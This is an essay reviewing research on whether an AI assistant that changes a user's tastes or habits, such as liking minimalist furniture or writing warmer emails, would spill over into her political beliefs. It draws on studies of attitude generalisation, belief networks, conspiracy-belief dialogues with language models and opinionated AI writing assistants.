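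There are good reasons not to rely on that result. The researchers divided the students after seeing how they responded, so the 65 may have differed from the rest in other ways. The change also might not have come from association. Students can learn from a professor's grade how strict the marking is meant to be, and could sensibly apply that to the next essay even if they were too stubborn to revise their view of the first. Steele and Ostrom found a similar pattern in people's sentencing of criminals in 1974, and explained it as a shift in the scale people were using. In the full sample of students, the measure of gut reactions showed no effect on either essay, so there was no sign of the automatic spread that is supposed to come first.

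Linne's doctoral dissertation, *Targeting one Attitude to Change Another* (2021), reviews this line of research and reports six experiments with 1,024 participants. In one experiment, a right-wing populist whom most participants rejected influenced them more on topics he had not mentioned than on those he had. Linne nevertheless concludes that there is not enough evidence to accept the model in its current form. There is strong evidence that stated attitudes generalise and that similarity affects how much they do, but much weaker evidence for displacement and for the automatic process meant to underlie both generalisation and displacement.

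I'd expect this verdict to hold for assistants too.

### From minimalist design to taxation

Suppose the assistant makes the woman fonder of minimalist design by suggesting, over several weeks, a plain table, a plain lamp and some nearly empty shelves, and describing each warmly. The variety should help the liking to spread. Reichmann, Hütter and colleagues, in *Variability and abstraction in evaluative conditioning*, found that people extended a liking to new items more readily after seeing several different examples with a shared feature than after seeing one example repeatedly. The woman's purchases are all plain, so she may come to like plainness itself and not only that table.

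She should then find the things she associates with plain furniture more attractive, such as plain crockery, uncluttered kitchens, shops that sell such things and websites with a lot of white space. She might also warm to less closely related ideas, such as owning less. She may come to dislike ornate furniture too, and that dislike could spread further than the liking. *The relative contribution of response bias and weighting-of-similarity bias to negative asymmetry* (Ram and Liberman, 2019) describes a tendency to generalise negative attitudes more widely than positive ones.

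Now suppose she learns that a furniture company paid for the recommendations. She might decide she doesn't like the table after all, and distrust the company's lamps for the same reason. But she has no reason to distrust plain crockery from a different shop, so she might go on liking it. Liking the crockery but not the table would be displacement, though the experiments suggest she would more likely keep some of her liking for the table too.

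Taxation is a different matter. An income tax doesn't look like a shelf, the two don't belong to any common category, and one rarely brings the other to mind. Association therefore gives her new liking no direct way to reach her views on tax. It could only get there through a chain of other attitudes, from minimalism to decluttering, then to buying less, then to disapproving of consumer culture, and finally to favouring a tax on luxury goods. If her liking for minimalism rose by 0.40 SD and half the effect were lost at each of the four steps, the last attitude would shift by

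$$0.40 \times 0.5^4 = 0.025 \text{ SD}$$

The loss of half at each step is only an illustration. The actual loss may be larger, since Cruz and Brannon and colleagues detected no spread to distant topics.

Her views on taxation are also likely to be older and more settled than the attitudes studied in most of these experiments. Researchers often use invented aliens or unfamiliar products because people have no existing opinion of them. A person who has argued about taxes for twenty years has many other reasons for her view, and any slight liking carried over from a bookshelf would be only one influence among many.

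This depends on whether she sees a similarity, though, and people make different connections. If she already thinks of minimalism as a protest against waste, she will see a much closer link to environmental policy than someone who just likes tidy rooms would. Some political questions also resemble the taste itself, such as a council proposal to ban billboards from the high street. If she has never given billboards much thought and now finds visual clutter unpleasant, she could well support the ban, even though the assistant never mentioned it.

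## Whether changing one belief changes the others

A new taste in furniture is unlikely to change a person's views on tax through association. Yet people's politics are often easy to guess from their tastes. DellaPosta, Shi and Macy (2015) looked for such links in the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their lives and opinions for over 40 years. They found 14,436 statistically significant correlations. Liberals were more likely to enjoy jazz, blues and reggae, while conservatives were more likely to enjoy country and gospel. Conservatives were also more likely to say that a child could make modern art, and liberals were more likely to read horoscopes.

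These correlations could arise even if no taste had ever directly changed anyone's politics, though they do make spillover look plausible. If people who like reggae tend to be liberal, perhaps coming to like reggae makes a person slightly more liberal.

### How sorting can link tastes to politics

Correlated opinions could instead have a common cause, such as age or social class. DellaPosta and colleagues controlled for traits like these, but much of the correlation remained. They then built a computer simulation, which mainly assumed that people spend more time with others like themselves and pick up opinions from the people they spend time with. The simulated people had no reason to connect one opinion with another, but their opinions became correlated anyway.

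For example, suppose two colleagues who eat lunch together both like reggae and, by chance, both favour higher taxes. A third joins them because of the music and gradually adopts their view on taxes. A fourth joins because of their view on taxes and starts listening to reggae. A survey of the office would now find that taste in music predicts opinions on tax, though nobody reasoned from one to the other. In the simulation, this process also greatly amplified any slight influence that people's backgrounds had on their opinions. The simulation shows that sorting could have produced the correlations in the actual survey, but not how many of them arose this way.

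Sorting does leave one slow way for taste to affect politics. The third colleague's view of taxes changed because a taste in music led to meeting new people. If an assistant got the woman interested in folk dancing, she might make friends at the classes and come to share some of their politics. That would count as spillover, but it would take months and depend on whom she met. She is less likely to meet people through pale wood furniture, which she mostly enjoys at home.

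Political attitudes can also shape tastes. Political Science Now's *The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes* describes a study of why American liberals like lattes more than conservatives do. Income, gender and the local availability of lattes predicted who drank them, but none explained the link with politics. Attitudes to globalisation explained it best, since conservatives tended to avoid foreign-sounding products in general. If that is right, persuading a conservative to try lattes would not necessarily make him more supportive of free trade.

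In *How we connect our political beliefs*, an interview with Grossmann (2022), the psychologist Mark Brandt describes research in which he and his colleagues used surveys that had questioned the same people repeatedly. The correlations between attitudes in a single survey closely matched the correlations between people's average positions over ten years. The correlations therefore mostly reflect lasting differences between people, and they are little help in predicting how changing one of a person's opinions would affect the rest.

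### Static and dynamic constraint

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, used the word "constraint" for what ties a person's beliefs together. Static constraint is how well we can predict one of a person's attitudes from another. For example, someone who opposes expanding Social Security, the American state pension, probably also opposes federal aid to education. Dynamic constraint is the tendency of a change in one belief to cause changes in related beliefs. Spillover between beliefs requires dynamic constraint.

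Whether two opinions are correlated across people doesn't determine whether changing one changes the other. Coppock and Green illustrate this with a group of people whose opinions on two issues are unrelated. Suppose something makes everyone more favourable to the first issue by the same amount, and this shift makes them all equally more favourable to the second. Both opinions have changed in every person, but they remain uncorrelated across the group.

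Converse thought that strict logic accounts for few of the ties between beliefs. People more often receive their opinions in "packages" from movements and parties, and learn which opinions go together without learning why. A taste for plainness, for example, can be packaged with quite different views about progress. Like the Amish, the Shakers, a celibate American sect, dressed plainly and withdrew from the secular world. But while the Amish are wary of many machines, the Shakers prized labour-saving devices and invented an early washing machine.

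Converse did describe one experiment in which beliefs seemed to adjust without any prompting. The psychologist William McGuire scattered the parts of several logical arguments across a long questionnaire for students and never pointed out that they were connected. When the students answered again a week later, their answers were less inconsistent. Thinking about the statements at around the same time may have been enough to cause the change. But those statements were logically connected, whereas a preference about tables doesn't logically imply any view about prison sentences.

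### Testing whether a change spreads

Converse believed that dynamic constraint was weak among ordinary voters, but he had no experiment that tested this directly. Coppock and Green ran their newspaper experiment on workers from Mechanical Turk (an online marketplace for small jobs), members of the Lucid survey panel, and an "elite" sample of congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and people in finance. Converse had expected elites to hold more tightly connected beliefs, and in the static sense they did. The elite sample's answers to questions on different topics had an average correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.06 on Mechanical Turk and 0.00 on Lucid.

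The opinion pieces changed minds on the topics they discussed, in all three samples. They did almost nothing to views on the other topics, even among the elite:

| Sample | People | Effect on the topic discussed | Effect on the other topics | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 3,001 | 0.42 SD | 0.004 SD | 0.8% |
| Elite | 2,181 | 0.22 SD | 0.01 SD | 6.4% |
| Lucid | 2,524 | 0.245 SD | −0.02 SD | −9.4% |

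Participants answered four questions on each topic, so the three samples gave 48 estimates of the effect on the topic discussed and 144 of the effect on other topics. Thirty-nine of the 48 were statistically significant, compared with nine of the 144. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results among the 144, and none of the nine remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Coppock and Green also surveyed participants again ten days and a month later. The direct effects had faded somewhat but persisted, and views on the other topics still hadn't changed, so measuring too early doesn't explain the lack of spillover.

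*Errata On Coppock and Green (2022)* corrects the published article's pooled transfer ratio from 1.4% to −1.7%, which still doesn't differ reliably from zero. Readers who decided that the state wastes money on railways had a reason to doubt how it runs veterans' hospitals, but they didn't seem to apply it.

A second study asked 1,087 people whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For some, chosen at random, the question specified employers with deeply held religious convictions. Those words raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.41 points in a repeat with 2,954 people. Participants then answered four related questions about prayer in public schools, a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage, and whether local officials could refuse marriage licences on religious grounds. The added words had no consistent effect on these answers.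 Support for the ban rose by 0.22 points in the first sample, but the estimate was very uncertain, and the rise was only 0.05 points in the larger repeat.

This second study is weaker evidence than the newspaper experiment because the extra words changed the question. Participants may have agreed with a narrower claim without changing their attitude, so there may have been no change to spread to their other views.

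The third study tested a case where spillover seemed likely. It repeated an experiment by the political scientists Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White, who showed people one of two graphs of American income inequality. Both graphs used the same data, but one had a stretched vertical axis that exaggerated the rise. People who saw that version were more likely to believe inequality had increased, by 26 percentage points in the original experiment and 23 in the repeat. Their belief that the economic system is fair was 0.18 SD lower in the original and 0.07 SD lower in the repeat, and neither difference was statistically significant. A small effect remains possible, since both differences were in the expected direction. But a person can also consistently believe that inequality has grown and that the system is fair.

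Coppock and Green acknowledge that the people who changed their minds in these studies may be those whose beliefs are only loosely connected, while people with tightly connected beliefs resist the initial change. The same could apply to tastes. Someone who sees minimalist furniture as a sign of liberal snobbery might well feel differently about liberals if he came to love it, but he is also the least likely to take an assistant's advice to buy it.

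### Pointing out the connection

People might adjust their other beliefs if they noticed a connection. Keskintürk (2025), in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, turned this idea into a simple model. Inconsistent beliefs are uncomfortable, but searching one's memory for them takes effort. A person therefore brings a second belief into line with the first only when the discomfort outweighs the effort:

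$$\lambda d^2 > ck$$

*d* is the gap between the two beliefs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *λ* is how much such a gap bothers the person. The effort of searching is *k*. The multiplier *c* is 1 when nothing hints at a connection, and shrinks as outside cues make the connection more obvious. Suppose *λ* is 1 and the gap is 0.4, so the discomfort is 0.16. If the search takes an effort of 0.25, the person leaves the second belief alone. A cue that halves the effort to 0.125 makes the second belief worth revising.

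In an experiment with 2,414 Americans, Keskintürk tested whether changing one belief changes another. Some participants saw factual information about income inequality and others about social mobility, and some in each group also read a sentence saying that experts see a possible link between the two. The information strongly changed beliefs about the issue it covered but didn't reliably change beliefs about the other issue, with or without the extra sentence. For people who read that sentence, the estimated effects on the other issue were in the expected direction but very imprecise, and one tentative sentence is a mild cue. When Keskintürk showed participants their own answers on the two issues, most judged them consistent, so they may have seen no need to change them.

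Keskintürk originally decided not to try to publish the experiment, and says that most researchers who look for dynamic constraint don't publish their results. If so, the published studies probably overstate how often a change in one belief spreads to others.

A blunter prompt did change people's other views. Coppock and Green picked out people whose answers conflicted, mostly because they wanted a smaller government with fewer services but also more spending on education. They told a random half of these people about the contradiction, then asked everyone about five other areas of spending, including pensions, defence and foreign aid. Among those who favoured smaller government, the people told about the contradiction wanted less spending than the others, by 0.17 points in one sample and 0.15 in another, on a scale from −1 to 1. They may have been embarrassed rather than persuaded. Coppock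 and Green suggest that politicians come to hold consistent views in much the same way, because party leaders and commentators criticise them for being inconsistent.

*Networks of beliefs* (2025) presents a general theory of how beliefs change. According to the Complexity Science Hub, the discomfort people feel in this theory depends on how much attention they pay to their inconsistencies. An assistant could easily point out an inconsistency to a user, but it would have to bring up the user's political views to do so, and any change that followed would no longer come from a taste alone. In Keskintürk's model, *λ* is zero for the woman's views on pale wood and prison sentences, so she has no reason to revise either, however little effort it would take.

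### Predicting where a change will spread

An average across several topics could hide a change that spreads only to the closest ones. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks*, looked for this by mapping people's attitudes as a network. Each attitude is a point, and lines join attitudes that go together, so some are neighbours and others are several steps apart. They used the network to predict which other attitudes would change when one did. Then, in two experiments with 3,004 and 2,999 Americans, they changed people's attitudes on terrorism, crime or banking.

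Attitudes closer to the targeted one typically changed more. Brandt told Grossmann that these secondary changes were "not big", and added that persuasion seldom has a large effect even on its target. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt had also measured attitudes beforehand, which makes small changes easier to detect. Their experiments are good evidence that changing one attitude can change others, but little reason to expect a noticeable effect on an attitude several steps away.

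Even closely related beliefs don't always change together. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment by Karakaş and Jaeger in which a conversation with a language model weakened people's belief that eating meat is necessary or natural, but didn't change another of their beliefs about meat.

Other people can also create connections that weren't there before. In another experiment, Brandt and his colleagues told some participants that Democrats or Republicans liked a farm subsidy policy that few participants knew anything about. Those who were told this came to see the policy as connected to party loyalty and to almost every other attitude in the study. A taste could acquire political connections in the same way, for example if commentators started treating minimalist furniture as a sign of support for one party. In *Pluralistic Collapse*, DellaPosta analyses 44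 years of American survey data and argues that political divisions have spread to a wider range of opinions. A taste that is trivial when an assistant recommends it may therefore take on political meaning later.

### When undiscussed beliefs did change

Coppock and Green mention one experiment that is an exception to the usual pattern. In Broockman and Kalla's study, canvassers talked to voters on their doorsteps about transgender rights, and the conversations also changed voters' opinions on gay rights. Many voters probably think of the two issues together. The conversations may also have included remarks that applied directly to both issues, in which case the change in opinion on gay rights would not be spillover.

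The most striking positive result comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it. Some were then randomly assigned to discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to argue against it by responding to that person's reasons. The others talked with the same model about something else, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. The conversations had three rounds and lasted a little over eight minutes on average.

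In the first of two studies, with 774 people, the debunking conversation lowered belief in the chosen theory by 16.8 points more than the control conversation did, on a scale from 0 to 100 (1.15 SD). In the second study, the difference was 12.3 points (0.79 SD). In the first study, belief in the chosen theory showed no sign of recovering at follow-ups ten days and two months later.

The first study also measured belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories, leaving out any that a participant had just discussed. Average belief in them fell by 3.05 points after the debunking conversations and rose by 1.64 points after the control conversations, a difference of 0.21 SD. Two months later, the debunking group's average was still 2.46 points below its starting level. The effect was larger for theories that a participant had believed beforehand. Belief in those fell by 9.39 points in the debunking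 group and 3.32 points in the control group, and the groups still differed by 5.34 points after two months (95% confidence interval 2.29 to 8.40).

For the full set of theories, the transfer ratio immediately after the conversation is

$$\frac{0.21}{1.15} \approx 18\%$$

In points on the scale, the ratio is closer to 28%. Either figure is far above anything Coppock and Green found.

Only one study supports this spillover. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found the direct effect again with 955 people and a different model. Belief fell by 10 points among people who discussed a conspiracy theory, and by 5 points among those who discussed another poorly supported belief. But the study left out the questions about other theories, and it reported no results for beliefs that the conversation hadn't covered. *Does repetition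 increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (2026) lists the reverse effect, whether stronger belief in one conspiracy theory strengthens belief in others, as a question for future research.

### Why conspiracy beliefs might change together

Many conspiracy theories depend on the suspicion that powerful people routinely hide the truth. If a conversation about the moon landings weakened this suspicion, belief in many other conspiracy theories could weaken too. *A gateway conspiracy?* fits this account. People in the study who believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19 were more likely, six months later, to believe that fraud had decided the 2020 American election, and their general tendency to believe conspiracy theories had increased. Their COVID-19 beliefs were not randomly assigned, though, so something else may have caused both changes.

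A shared underlying belief can't be enough to make other attitudes change, because Coppock and Green's opinion pieces had a common theme too. A reader can accept that the government wastes money on railways without thinking less of government in general. Other attitudes change only if the argument alters the underlying belief rather than just appealing to it.

On this explanation, the woman's new taste would spread to her other views only if it came from a change in a broader belief. Suppose the assistant persuaded her that people should own few things and make them last, and she came to like plain, solid furniture as a result. Her opinions on fast fashion, and perhaps on waste policy, might change too. But the broader belief would cause those changes, and it might have changed her views on waste even if she hadn't bought any furniture. If she likes pale wood just because it brightens a dark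 flat, none of her other opinions depend on it.

Another possibility is that participants learned a way of reasoning they could use again. For example, the argument that someone would probably have talked if thousands of people had to keep a secret applies to both a faked moon landing and a staged terrorist attack. Costello and colleagues report that the AI encouraged critical thinking as well as offering evidence and innocent explanations. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* (2024) found that a chatbot can weaken a conspiracy belief just by asking people to justify it, and that prompting people to think about their reasons and doubts tends to have the same effect. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a systematic review, found that tasks meant to encourage analytical thinking also reduced such beliefs, though only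 slightly.

Boissin and colleagues found that it made no difference whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or to an expert. They conclude that the facts and evidence persuaded people. But facts about one event don't refute a theory about another, so the spillover needs a further explanation, such as a general lesson that people drew from the conversation.

People might also learn such lessons from everyday advice. If the assistant taught the woman to ask what a table costs per year of use, she might ask the same about a prison place. Depending on the answer, she could come to favour shorter or longer prison sentences. Across many users these changes could cancel out, so an experiment that compared only average opinions would miss them. Her liking for pale wood would be irrelevant, because she could learn to ask the question and then buy a different table.

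The third explanation is survey demand, meaning that participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. They were asked to rate 15 conspiracy theories just after an AI had spent several minutes arguing against another one, so the purpose wouldn't have been hard to guess. The persistence of the effect counts against this explanation, but not decisively, since the same researchers asked the same questions each time and some people may have wanted to appear consistent. Readers of the opinion pieces could also have tried to please the researchers, and their answers on other topics didn't change. But the connection between railways and a flat tax is much less obvious than the connection between two conspiracy theories.

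Participants' tendency to give the answers they think a researcher wants should produce little or no spillover from taste to politics, provided the experiment doesn't reveal its purpose. Someone who has just received advice about lamps wouldn't know which opinion on prisons the researcher wants. A political effect found under those conditions would be harder to dismiss as politeness than the effect on conspiracy beliefs.

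Beliefs about real conspiracies could help separate the three explanations. Costello and colleagues' questionnaire included three real conspiracies, one involving the tobacco industry. Participants who had learned to weigh evidence should go on believing in these, whereas participants who had become less suspicious in general, or who wanted to please the researchers, might start to doubt them too. The few participants who chose to discuss a real conspiracy didn't, on average, become less sure of it, but they made up only 1.2% of the total, and the AI had the evidence for that particular conspiracy available.

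Tastes also differ from conspiracy beliefs in how they relate to evidence. A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, so evidence against one theory can give a person grounds to doubt others. The woman doesn't need evidence to like a table, and she learns nothing about how well prisons work or how much a family needs to live on by discovering that she likes it.

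## Whether acting differently changes how people see themselves

The woman might learn something about herself from what she does, even though she learns nothing about prisons from liking pale wood. After six months with the assistant, she cooks without meat most evenings and writes warmer emails. She could notice this and conclude that she is a kind person. She might then feel that a kind person would want shorter prison sentences, and adjust her view to match.

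An AI assistant could change a person's political views by changing how she acts, even if her tastes stayed the same. Assistants seem to change what people write and choose more easily than what they like. But she would have to infer something about her character from her habits, and then infer a political opinion from her character. Most of the research tests only whether doing or writing something changes the attitude that the act expresses.

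### How an act can change an attitude

According to self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem developed in the 1960s and 1970s, people often work out their own attitudes by looking at what they do, much as they work out other people's. For example, a man who is asked whether he likes brown bread may reply that he supposes so, since he is always eating it.

Self-perception theory applies best to people who don't already have a clear attitude. Greenwald (1975) quotes Bem and a colleague as saying that people infer attitudes from behaviour only to the extent that their internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable". The theory therefore fits trivial subjects such as table legs, which many people have never formed an opinion about, but it fits long-held political views badly.

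The behaviour also has to lack an obvious outside cause. *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior*, a textbook chapter, discusses self-perception alongside a 1963 experiment in which Aronson and Carlsmith told young children not to play with an attractive toy. Some children heard a mild warning and others a severe one, and both groups left the toy alone. Afterwards, those given the mild warning tended to like the toy less. The severe warning gave children a clear reason for staying away, but those who heard the mild one could conclude that they hadn't much wanted the toy.

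Aronson and Carlsmith themselves explained the result by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when two of their thoughts conflict. On this account, the child wants the toy but is avoiding it for no good reason, which bothers him until he decides the toy is dull. Both theories predict he will like the toy less, so psychologists argued for years about how to tell them apart.

Greenwald describes one attempt to distinguish dissonance from self-perception by reminding people of their original attitude. If dissonance causes attitude change, a reminder should increase the change, because it makes the conflict between attitude and behaviour harder to ignore. The reminder should reduce the change if people are inferring their attitude from their behaviour, because they no longer need to infer it. So dissonance should matter most when people knowingly act against a view they hold, and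 self-perception when they hold no firm view.

People can also come to believe what they have said to suit an audience. In a 1978 experiment by Higgins and Rholes, students read an ambiguous description of a man and then described him to someone who supposedly liked or disliked him. They shaded their descriptions to suit the listener, and their own impressions later shifted in the same direction. In later experiments, this happened mainly when speakers wanted a shared understanding with the listener, and much less when they adjusted what they said for another purpose, such as a reward. A tenant who writes warmly to her landlord only to get the boiler fixed probably won't come to feel warmly about him.

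### Dissonance in 39 laboratories

Much of the classic evidence for dissonance comes from experiments in which people write an essay against their own opinion. Researchers remind some participants that they are free to refuse and instruct the rest to write. Those reminded can't blame the researcher for what they wrote, so they should feel more dissonance and change their minds more.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They based the study on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had found a very large effect of 2.40 SD but had only 10 people in each group. Some participants wrote an essay against their own opinion after a reminder that they could decline, some wrote one with little choice, and others wrote on a neutral topic.

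Having a choice made no significant difference to people's attitudes, but those who wrote against their own opinion ended up closer to the position they had argued for than those who wrote the neutral essay. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers describes the second result as support for the core of dissonance theory, while Vaidis stresses that the effect of choice did not appear.

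Both results also fit a less dramatic explanation, which is that people who spend several minutes thinking of arguments for a position may find some of them convincing, whether or not they chose the task. If so, writing can change people's attitudes without changing how they see themselves, and we would have little reason to expect the change to spread to unrelated topics.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

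An AI assistant that suggests the next sentence can lead people to write things they wouldn't otherwise have written, though they can always refuse its suggestions. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to show that this can change opinions on a public issue. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote without suggestions. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, set up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

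The assistants shifted the opinions in people's posts by about 0.5 SD. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had written with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group, a shift of 0.22 SD. The critical assistant shifted answers by 0.19 SD in the other direction. People's stated opinions therefore moved about 40% as far as the opinions in their posts.

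Few participants noticed the bias. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Only about 14% of participants guessed that the study was about whether the assistant would affect their opinions, which makes it less likely that they were trying to please the researchers.

Jakesch and colleagues offer self-perception as one explanation, alongside new information and a wish to go along with the assistant. They doubt that the arguments alone persuaded people, because the groups' posts differed from the first sentence, whereas persuasion should build gradually. But the assistant helped write that sentence, so the early difference is weak evidence of when the writer's own opinion changed. They also point out that the assistant strongly influenced people who accepted many of its suggestions, but those people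 chose to accept them and may already have been more open to its position.

A larger follow-up appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, and others read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without suggestions.

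On a five-point scale, participants who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. The list of arguments had a weaker effect. This suggests that something about the writing added to the effect of the arguments themselves, though the comparison doesn't show what. People may read a list once and forget it, while suggestions keep interrupting them as they decide what to say.

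In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure any change in each person's views. Those who wrote with the biased assistant, this time based on GPT-4, moved towards its position, while the control group's views didn't change.

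Roughly three-quarters of participants who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In the second experiment, the researchers told some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift.

Self-perception theory does not easily explain why the warnings failed. A person who knows that a biased tool suggested her words has an outside explanation for them, like the child who feared a severe punishment, so she should be less inclined to treat them as evidence of her own opinion. But she might have believed the warning and still assumed that she had accepted only the suggestions she agreed with.

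About 30% of those offered suggestions in the first experiment accepted none of them, yet Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that their attitudes shifted too. They can't have inferred an opinion from sentences they never accepted, though they may have written similar things in their own words. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the psychological cause. Besides dissonance and self-perception, Williams-Ceci suggests that the assistant's arguments may have been easier to bring to mind when people answered the survey. If that is the main cause, the effect might fade quickly. Neither experiment checked whether it lasted for weeks or months.

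All of these topics were societal issues, and the researchers measured opinions on the same issue that people had written about. The experiments therefore show that an assistant can change a political attitude by changing what somebody writes about it, but not that help with a recipe or a cover letter changes any political attitude. The survey in the first experiment also included questions on unrelated topics, to disguise its purpose. Comparing how the groups answered those questions would have been a small test of spillover, though still from a political topic.

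### Whose words they are

People can learn about themselves from a sentence only if they regard it as their own. They often seem willing to regard AI-written text that way. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on political questions. An AI model then produced another version, which the writers could edit until it reflected their view. They edited it only 23% of the time, and mostly made small changes. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI's version to their own, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better.

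Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI thought the AI versions came from people with more extreme and more confident opinions. Most writers said they wouldn't want an AI to make them seem more extreme. Yet when Röttger and colleagues warned a new group of writers that AI could distort how they came across, these writers edited no more than unwarned writers had and still preferred the AI's text about as often. The researchers measured how the writers came across to others, so the writers' own opinions may not have changed. But self-perception theory suggests that a person who sincerely endorses a stronger statement than she would have written may infer that she holds the stronger view.

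In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how people come to accept such text. They had 19 people write about social media with an opinionated assistant, then interviewed them while replaying the session. Participants described interrupting their own thinking to read each suggestion and ask themselves whether they agreed. Many accepted anything that didn't contradict their view, then added an example from their own lives. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted a series of criticisms because they "weren't wrong".

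These writers felt in control because they could always delete a suggestion, and people are more likely to draw conclusions from an act they think they chose freely. The writers also supported the AI's claim with their own memories. Bhat and colleagues found a matching pattern in records of 1,291 sessions from Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, where topics the AI suggested tended to appear in people's essays. But interviews and writing records can't show that any of this changed people's opinions.

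People may feel that everyday writing is less their own when AI helps with it. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 people write three pieces in varying order: an email alone, and a business proposal and a cover letter with AI suggestions available. On a seven-point scale, people rated their sense of ownership 0.85 to 1 point lower for the two pieces written with AI than for the email. Part of that gap could reflect the kind of document, because people may feel closer to an email than to a business proposal.

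Zhang and colleagues also gave half of the participants suggestions adapted to a sample of their earlier writing. This raised their sense of ownership by about 0.43 points, and they used more of the AI's text. An assistant that learns to write like the woman may therefore make it easier for her to see its words as her own. If its suggestions sound like somebody else, she can easily attribute the warmth of her emails to the assistant.

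People can also agree with a sentence without feeling that they wrote it, so Zhang's result doesn't contradict Röttger's. Agreement may be enough for a political opinion, because the sentence states what the writer is supposed to believe. A friendly closing line states no belief, so the woman can learn something about her character from it only if she thinks the friendliness came from her.

### Self-descriptions after talking to a chatbot

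The experiments on opinions skip the first half of this route, from behaviour to self-image. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) measured self-image directly. They asked 92 American adults to rate themselves from 0 to 100% on 20 personality traits before and after talking with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. They randomly assigned half of the participants to personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and the other half to impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular on the internet.

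To find out what the chatbot's personality was, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged its answers. The participants' impressions of the chatbot matched these averages closely. The researchers then calculated how far each participant was from the chatbot by adding up the differences across all the traits:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{20} |s_i - a_i|$$

Here *s* is the participant's rating of themselves on trait *i*, and *a* is the chatbot's rating, both as proportions from 0 to 1. Among those who discussed personal topics, the average distance between participant and chatbot fell from 4.19 to 3.83, or from about 21 to about 19 percentage points per trait across the 20 traits. After impersonal conversations, it fell by less than one percentage point per trait, which could be due to chance.

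The shift was small compared with the ordinary variation in people's answers. Across both groups, participants' second ratings differed from their first by about 8 points per trait, up or down. Most of those who discussed personal topics (33 of 46) said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves. People in this group also became slightly more alike, since they had all moved towards the same chatbot.

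Longer conversations were weakly correlated with larger shifts (0.245). Conversations lasted between 5 and 15 minutes, and people could stop whenever they liked after the first 5 minutes. Those who got on well with the chatbot may have both talked for longer and changed more, so the correlation doesn't show that talking for longer causes larger shifts.

The main result may have arisen because a friendly conversation about people's hopes made them feel better about themselves. Of the 20 traits, 12 were positive, and GPT-4o probably rated itself highly on those. People who felt better about themselves would therefore give ratings closer to those of GPT-4o, or of any other agreeable partner. Everyone talked with the same chatbot, but researchers could test this explanation by randomly assigning people to chatbots with different personalities and seeing whether a gloomy one makes its users describe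 themselves as gloomier.

Li and colleagues asked the second set of questions straight after the conversation and never followed participants up. They describe the shifts as short-term, but suggest that they could accumulate because some changes of this kind last in conversations between people. The study is modest evidence that talking with an assistant can briefly change how people describe themselves. Li and colleagues didn't ask about moral or political views, so the study provides no evidence about how such a change would affect them. Asking an assistant about lamps may not affect self-descriptions at all, since it is more like chatting about cats than discussing one's life.

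### From one habit to another

If a new habit changes how people see themselves, it should affect what else they do. Environmental researchers have tested this more than anyone else, because they hope that a person who starts recycling will go on to save energy or eat less meat. They call this effect behavioural spillover. In 2019, Maki and colleagues published a meta-analysis of experiments in which researchers encouraged people to take up one environmentally friendly behaviour and then measured other such behaviours.

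The researchers found that encouraging one green behaviour slightly increased people's intentions to do other green things, but did not increase how much they did them. The average effect on behaviour was very slightly negative. A person who has just started recycling may sincerely mean to drive less, or may think she ought to say so. Either way, an experiment that asked only about intentions would have given a misleadingly positive result.

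Spillover was more likely when the two behaviours were similar and when the experiment appealed to people's own reasons for acting. The second finding fits self-perception theory. Someone whose employer pays her to cycle to work can put her cycling down to the money, but someone who cycles because she cares about the air learns something about her values, or at least has them confirmed.

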